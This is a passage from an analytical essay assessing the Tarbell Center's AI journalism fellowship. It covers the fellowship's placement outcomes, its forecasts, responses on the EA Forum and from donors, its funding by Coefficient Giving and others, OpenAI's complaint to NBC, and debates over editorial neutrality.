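The second claim is that Tarbell makes reporting better. In September 2025 the Tarbell Center reported that its fellowship had made 25 placements and that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. The rest were freelancing, had stayed at their placements with another year of Tarbell funding, or had left for other work that Tarbell considered valuable.

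That percentage is based on very few people. Only five of the first year's seven fellows seem to have been full-time. If all seven fellows in 2024 were full-time, there were twelve full-time alumni by 2025, and 42% would be five of them. If one more had got a job, the figure would have been 50%.

Five out of twelve may be a good result when newsrooms are cutting jobs. But Tarbell accepted fewer than one in a hundred applicants for the first cohort, and people who can get through a selection like that will often find work without help.

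The first cohort's results also had little to do with AI. In its application for 2024, Tarbell described what four of the fellows were doing. *TIME* had hired one, who expected to cover global development, and Semafor had hired another to write about nuclear policy and national security. A third had philanthropic funding to cover risks from AI, and a fourth was finishing a *New Yorker* article on violence between partners. The fellowship was not yet restricted to AI, so this is not a failure. Tarbell also said that the fourth fellow's article about nursing homes would probably lead to major legislation, but that article appeared in 2022, before the fellowship began in 2023.

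Tarbell made two numerical forecasts in the same application. In one, it gave a 60% chance that in five years at least one in five of the 2024 fellows would be working at a major newsroom (one with more than five million monthly readers), with at least 20% of their writing about AI. Nobody can score this forecast until about 2029, and people may disagree about how to score it. Tarbell expected five fellows but got seven, so "one in five" could now mean one person or two.

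The forecast is modest. If each of five fellows has the same chance *p* of meeting the condition, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this equal to 60% gives a *p* of about 17%, so Tarbell was in effect predicting that a typical fellow would probably not be covering AI at a large outlet five years later.

The other forecast was about Tarbell Voices, a six-month pilot meant to help 10 to 20 people each write one article about AI a month. Tarbell gave a 70% chance that the group would publish at least three articles in major outlets, which was a low target given that participants would write roughly 60 to 120. The pilot should have ended in September 2024, so the forecast can be scored if it took place. But Tarbell did not list Voices among its programmes in 2025 and does not seem to have published a result.

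### Is their reporting better?

Jobs are at best an indirect sign of good journalism. The most direct evidence comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Several fellows had interviewed him, and when he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in 2025, he wrote that they often asked better questions and wrote better articles than more senior journalists. He said they had read the paper they were asking about, pressed him on its limitations, and made far fewer factual errors in their articles than he was used to. He added that by "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him.

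Hobbhahn is well placed to spot mistakes in articles about his own research, and his praise is specific enough to take seriously, but it is one man's impression. He shares Tarbell's concern about AI risk and was explaining why Tarbell should get funding. He also saw only the fellows who chose to write about his field, and he can't tell whether Tarbell taught them to prepare so carefully or they already did.

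Tani, writing for a less sympathetic audience, thought fellows had produced interesting work and "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some favourable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But his own employer, Semafor, ended a fellow's placement after several weeks without publishing anything by them, and Tani does not explain why.

Tarbell also trains journalists outside the fellowship. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a one-day workshop that Tarbell held in Washington with the research organisation FAR.AI. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI explained how models can come to pursue goals their developers did not intend, and other speakers covered biological weapons, chip exports and jobs. The workshop sounds useful, but the organisers did not mention any attempt to find out whether it improved the participants' journalism.

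### What would have happened without Tarbell?

None of this evidence includes a comparison with what the fellows and newsrooms would have done without Tarbell, so we can't tell how much of the results to credit to it. A fellow who breaks a story at NBC might have broken it as an ordinary employee, or another reporter might have broken it a week later. Similarly, fellows who write accurate articles might always have done so.

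In their November 2022 plan, Crosson and his colleagues at Training for Good proposed to measure the programme's effect by estimating what each fellow would achieve over a lifetime and subtracting what that person would have achieved anyway. This is the right quantity, but it is close to impossible to measure for a whole career.

An easier test would be to compare Tarbell's fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, and there must be some among the hundreds it has rejected. Tarbell could find out how many of those applicants now cover AI, and ask outside editors to rate articles by both groups without knowing who wrote them. The first cohorts were too small for this to show much, but the comparison is becoming more useful each year, with 16 fellows in 2025 and 20 planned for 2026.

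In the 2022 plan, the team also promised an external review of Training for Good between July and December 2023, partly to guard against "motivated reasoning", and intended to publish it by default. The review does not seem to have been published. Tarbell did not cite one in its application for 2024 or in its 2025 appeal, where a favourable review would have been very useful. The plan for a review may simply have lapsed as Training for Good split up.

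## How did the EA Forum and outside critics respond?

EA Forum readers upvoted Crosson's posts but hardly discussed them. There was fuller debate under michel's post, among donors on Manifund and, from late 2025, in the press. Critics in the press objected that people who fear AI are paying for news about it.

### Votes on the Forum

The EA Forum's *Journalism* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists the scores:

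| Post | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for the 2023 fellowship (Crosson) | September 2022 | 81 | 0 |
| Plan for Training for Good (Crosson and colleagues) | November 2022 | 82 | 1 |
| Call for the 2024 fellowship (Crosson) | September 2023 | 58 | 1 |
| Hiring notice for three roles (Crosson) | July 2024 | 48 | 1 |
| Call for the 2025 fellowship (Tarbell) | January 2025 | 62 | 0 |
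| *The Case for Journalism on AI* (michel) | February 2025 | 95 | 5 |
| *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (Bernath) | October 2025 | 31 | 0 |
| Call for the 2026 fellowship (Tarbell) | November 2025 | 22 | 0 |

Upvotes on the calls for applications are weak evidence that anyone had weighed Crosson's case and accepted it. Readers may upvote a call because they think journalism is neglected, because the stipend looks generous, or because a friend might want to apply. Crosson's first call contained almost no argument, yet it scored higher than the 2023 call, which did contain one.

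The only person to comment on the November 2022 plan praised the team for having the courage to close mediocre programmes. The only comment on the 2023 call noted that the fellowship was now listed on a board of opportunities for effective altruists. Neither person discussed whether journalism makes AI safer. Forum readers were willing to talk about the subject, since another user's short question in November 2024 about finding an investigative journalist in AI safety received nine comments, despite scoring only 4 karma. Crosson's six posts on the same page received five comments in total.

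### Is scepticism bad journalism?

Michel's post made more claims that readers could dispute. One was Michel's complaint, with links to two articles as examples, that many outlets do not take rapid AI progress seriously and treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype.

A commenter thought it would be "a huge mistake" to make support for AI journalism depend on views like this. Both articles seemed fine to the commenter because they gave evidence for their conclusions, which michel simply disagreed with. The commenter argued that anyone who wants accurate journalism cannot rule out the sceptical view in advance, especially when some AI leaders' actions do not match their words. The commenter added that excluding sceptics would be tactically foolish for a coalition against AI harms, because sceptical blogs are good at collecting examples of AI systems that failed or did harm.

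Michel called this "really fair pushback" and conceded that sceptical coverage is legitimate and that the charge of hype has some basis. But michel still objected that most articles seemed either to accept all the companies' claims or to dismiss them all, and that few presented the best arguments on both sides. Michel also argued that the case for more journalists did not depend on any particular view of AI, because thin coverage is a problem whoever is right.

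Another commenter agreed strongly, but said the problem was articles that give no reasons, not articles with extreme conclusions. In this commenter's view, someone could write an excellent article arguing that AI will improve itself explosively by 2027, or that it is only fancy autocomplete, but writers of bad articles only reword a press release or express a dislike of Silicon Valley. A further commenter suspected that michel had meant journalists who are too sceptical to look at the arguments.

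The exchange was useful because it led to judging reporters by how they work rather than by what they believe. By that standard, a reporter who studies the evidence and concludes that the danger is exaggerated has done the job well, while one who repeats a safety researcher's warning without checking it has not. Nobody offered data on how common each kind of article is, so michel's revised complaint is still an impression.

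Tarbell only partly adopted the new standard. Seven months later, in its appeal on Manifund, it still blamed poor coverage partly on sceptical journalists who had not studied the evidence. This is close to the last commenter's version, but it assumes that reporters who study the evidence will become less sceptical, and some may not.

### What donors said

The donors who commented on the Tarbell Center's Manifund appeal were mostly enthusiastic. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500 after speaking to Crosson for about an hour and a half, was the most critical. He wanted much more coverage of AI and thought Tarbell had done the best job of producing it so far. Hobbhahn's praise for the fellows also encouraged him. But he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted he had not done many calculations.

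His worry about growth has become more relevant since. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts Tarbell's earlier grantmaking at about $400,000 over four years. The new fund is meant to give out 25 times as much in about fifteen months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. Tarbell has little experience of choosing which newsroom should get half a million dollars, which is a different job from choosing which freelancer should get $5,000.

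Abramovitch also disliked the way Tarbell was raising money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, had promised to match donations up to a total of $200,000. He thought that matching campaigns create a tragedy of the commons, as does hard competition for donors other than Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Each charity gains by competing for the same few donors, but the charities as a group don't. The complaint is reasonable for most charities, but a journalism nonprofit has a special reason to want many donors, because its critics will ask who pays for the reporting.

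Other commenters valued Tarbell for reasons that those critics might quote. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called its publication *Transformer* "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". Nick Saraev, who makes videos about AI, liked the idea of making the public more concerned about dangers it still regards as science fiction. Both were describing something other than a neutral news service, though they have no say over what Tarbell's fellows write.

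The campaign raised $28,650 through Manifund. In September 2026 Crosson announced that Tarbell had returned all the money and would not use the site again, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud, and pleaded guilty for her part in it.

### Who pays for Tarbell?

Tarbell could return that money easily, because small donors provide almost none of its income. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, lists everything it has found that the Tarbell Center received from 2022 to autumn 2026:

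| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven small donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The total is just under $26 million, including the donations Tarbell later returned. Coefficient Giving manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. At least $807,000 of Tallinn's money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI.

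All the large funders worry about AI risk, and at least one of them stated that as its reason for giving. *Training for Good*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists a $999,000 grant from September 2023 under a programme to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. The grant paid for the fellowship and for Training for Good's general costs. Crosson advertised the fellowship that same month to people who wanted to reduce risks from AI, so donor and recipient seem to have agreed on what the fellowship was for.

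### OpenAI's complaint

The funding became a public issue through the NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against its nonprofit critics. Tani reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story, helps to fund Tarbell. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

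OpenAI had a point, because readers should have known from the start that an organisation in the story had given money to the organisation that paid the story's author. The institute provides a very small share of Tarbell's income, but readers can't decide whether that matters unless they know about it. None of this suggests that the story was wrong. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

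Crosson replied that Tarbell keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He thought it telling that OpenAI had attacked the reporter's funding but not the findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors, but would not discuss it on the record. Their account is believable, because an editor has little reason to take orders from an outside charity. But these newsrooms were getting reporters for free, so they were unlikely to criticize the arrangement.

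Coefficient Giving also said it is not involved in coverage decisions. Its statement came from its communications director, Naina Bajekal. She is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four fellows. Tani had trouble finding a neutral judge. He emailed a leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit media, who declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Tani himself thought the fellows had done good work and that newsrooms short of money would find it hard to refuse eager young reporters. But he wrote that trust in the media is at a record low, and that editors may want to think twice about journalists paid by "an outside organization with an ideological point of view". He also saw the arrangement as part of a wider loosening of old rules in an industry where outlets take a cut of sales of the products they recommend.

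### What the Washington Examiner found

A few weeks earlier, the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, had made the stronger accusation that donors sceptical of AI were paying to put reporters in newsrooms, and that these reporters then amplified the donors' concerns. It based this on a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, which found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects.

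The *Examiner*'s review did not check whether other AI reporters at the same outlets wrote less about AI safety and regulation, which were major news in 2025. Many of its examples also have little to do with what Tarbell's donors fear most. Fellows wrote about deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' energy use, which are ordinary subjects for a technology desk. The *Examiner* acknowledged that some fellows also covered good news about AI, but pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers.

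There was better evidence for its suspicion in Tarbell's own recruitment. According to the *Examiner*, Tarbell's website promised to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But the Forum call for the 2025 fellowship, the cohort under review, had asked for people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. That wording could easily have discouraged good applicants who were unconcerned from applying, though it doesn't prove that Tarbell rejected any. Tarbell removed the phrase from the 2026 call, which it published in the same month as the *Examiner*'s article.

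Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a newsletter article, makes the same objection more crudely, tracing the money to "a left-wing tech billionaire". Critics had attacked a similar scheme before. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped create, paid for AI policy fellows in Senate offices. In both cases critics worried that a donor could gain influence by providing staff to an institution that was short of them.

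### What a firewall leaves out

Crosson's reply to OpenAI covers what happens after a fellow arrives in a newsroom, but most of Tarbell's influence comes earlier, when it chooses the fellows. Suppose a hundred equally good reporters apply for 16 places, and half of them fear AI while the other half think the fear is overblown. If Tarbell chooses 16 who fear it and never contacts their editors again, it has kept its promise not to direct coverage. The newsrooms have still gained 16 reporters who are likely to notice some stories and miss others.

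Tarbell also influences which subjects get reporters. Roush reported that it leaves all editorial decisions on its new grants to the newsrooms, but Tarbell has published a list of priority areas and will choose among the applicants. A newsroom that wants the money has a reason to propose an investigation of AI companies, even if its editors would have preferred to hire a housing reporter. This matters more when newsrooms are shrinking. The *Examiner* reported that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Nobody has shown that the fellow replaced anyone, but a newsroom that loses reporters on other subjects and gains a free one on AI will cover AI more than its editors might have chosen.

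The hope of more money can also influence coverage without anyone giving instructions. Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay another year, and it depends on Coefficient Giving for nearly 90% of its funding. A fellow who wants an extension, or a newsroom that wants a second grant, may avoid a story that would embarrass the funders. This would be hard to detect because the story would never appear.

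There is some evidence that the funders were not quietly getting the coverage they wanted. Tani described Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, yet he wrote that fellows had published stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A fellow's investigation of Coefficient Giving itself would be even better evidence.

### Can Tarbell be neutral?

Bernath gave three reasons why Tarbell is not an advocacy group. First, Tarbell is probably wrong about some things, and will not find out which if it only supports people who agree with it. Second, a reputation for manipulating the press would damage the whole effort to reduce existential risk from AI. Third, editors want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction, and it is hard to tell in advance which stories are relevant to existential risk, so Tarbell has to fund a lot of reporting on related subjects.

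Of Bernath's three reasons for neutrality, only truth-seeking is a reason to value it for its own sake. His argument about perception is that obvious advocacy would backfire, which is also a reason for an advocate to be subtle. His practical argument depends on what editors want, so it becomes weaker if they start asking for stories about superintelligence. Bernath deserves credit for being candid with Forum readers who shared his concerns, but a critic could fairly say that two of his three reasons are about tactics.

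Even so, a programme with a purpose can be neutral about many things. A cancer charity that pays for a health reporter can accept whatever the reporter finds about a particular drug, but it would be much less likely to keep paying one who concluded that cancer gets too much attention. Tarbell's position seems similar. It can sincerely not mind whether a fellow finds that a company kept or broke its promises, but it cannot be neutral about whether AI deserves more reporters, since the belief that it does is why Tarbell exists.

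The hard case in between is one where most fellows conclude, after a year of careful work, that catastrophe is very unlikely. Crosson argues that good decisions depend on accurate information, so on his own terms this would be a success, and it might save his donors from wasting a lot of money. But a donor who gave to build a community focused on catastrophic risk might see it as a failure and stop giving. Tarbell could survive the loss of any other funder, but it probably couldn't stay its present size without Coefficient Giving. So its neutrality about how likely catastrophe is depends partly on how Coefficient Giving would react, and a firewall between Tarbell and the newsrooms can't control that.

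### Is this unusual?

Philanthropists have paid for reporting on technology before. The Markup, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, started with money from several large foundations, including $2 million from the Knight Foundation, according to Fortune (2018). Those foundations presumably also thought that technology needed more scrutiny. But The Markup published under its own name, so readers could look up who paid for it. A Tarbell fellow's story appears as an NBC or Bloomberg story, and readers have no reason to look up Tarbell unless the newsroom mentions it.

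AI companies and their investors spend money on journalism too. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project and an AI fellowship at the Lenfest Institute, as Abu-Fadel noted, which makes its objection to outside funding look selective. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) reports that technology companies have often concentrated their support for journalism in places where regulators were pressing them hardest. It also says that the *Washington Post*, which Jeff Bezos owns, has published editorials and opinion columns in favour of data centres, often without clearly disclosing that he is Amazon's largest shareholder. The Pulitzer Center funds AI reporting too, so it is not a disinterested observer, but its examples still suggest that the funders and owners behind AI coverage have differing interests. They are a poor defence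 of Tarbell, though, because other funders' conflicts of interest do not remove any that Tarbell has.

Tarbell does not seem to have lost many partners over the criticism. By autumn 2026 the Tarbell Center listed CBS News among its past hosts, and NPR was benefiting from both of the new fund's first grants. Crosson told Semafor that the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, and described firewalls between donors and Tarbell and between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Kevin Roose, whose show *Machine Gods* received the larger grant, said that his co-host, Casey Newton, had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered. NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, who examines NPR's conduct from outside the newsroom, wrote about the show in a November column, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026).

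Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000, but it only asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Asking wasn't enough in NBC's case, where the network added its disclosure after OpenAI complained. Tarbell could require disclosure on every story it funds. That would not affect who gets chosen or which subjects get reporters, but readers would at least know whom to ask about those choices.
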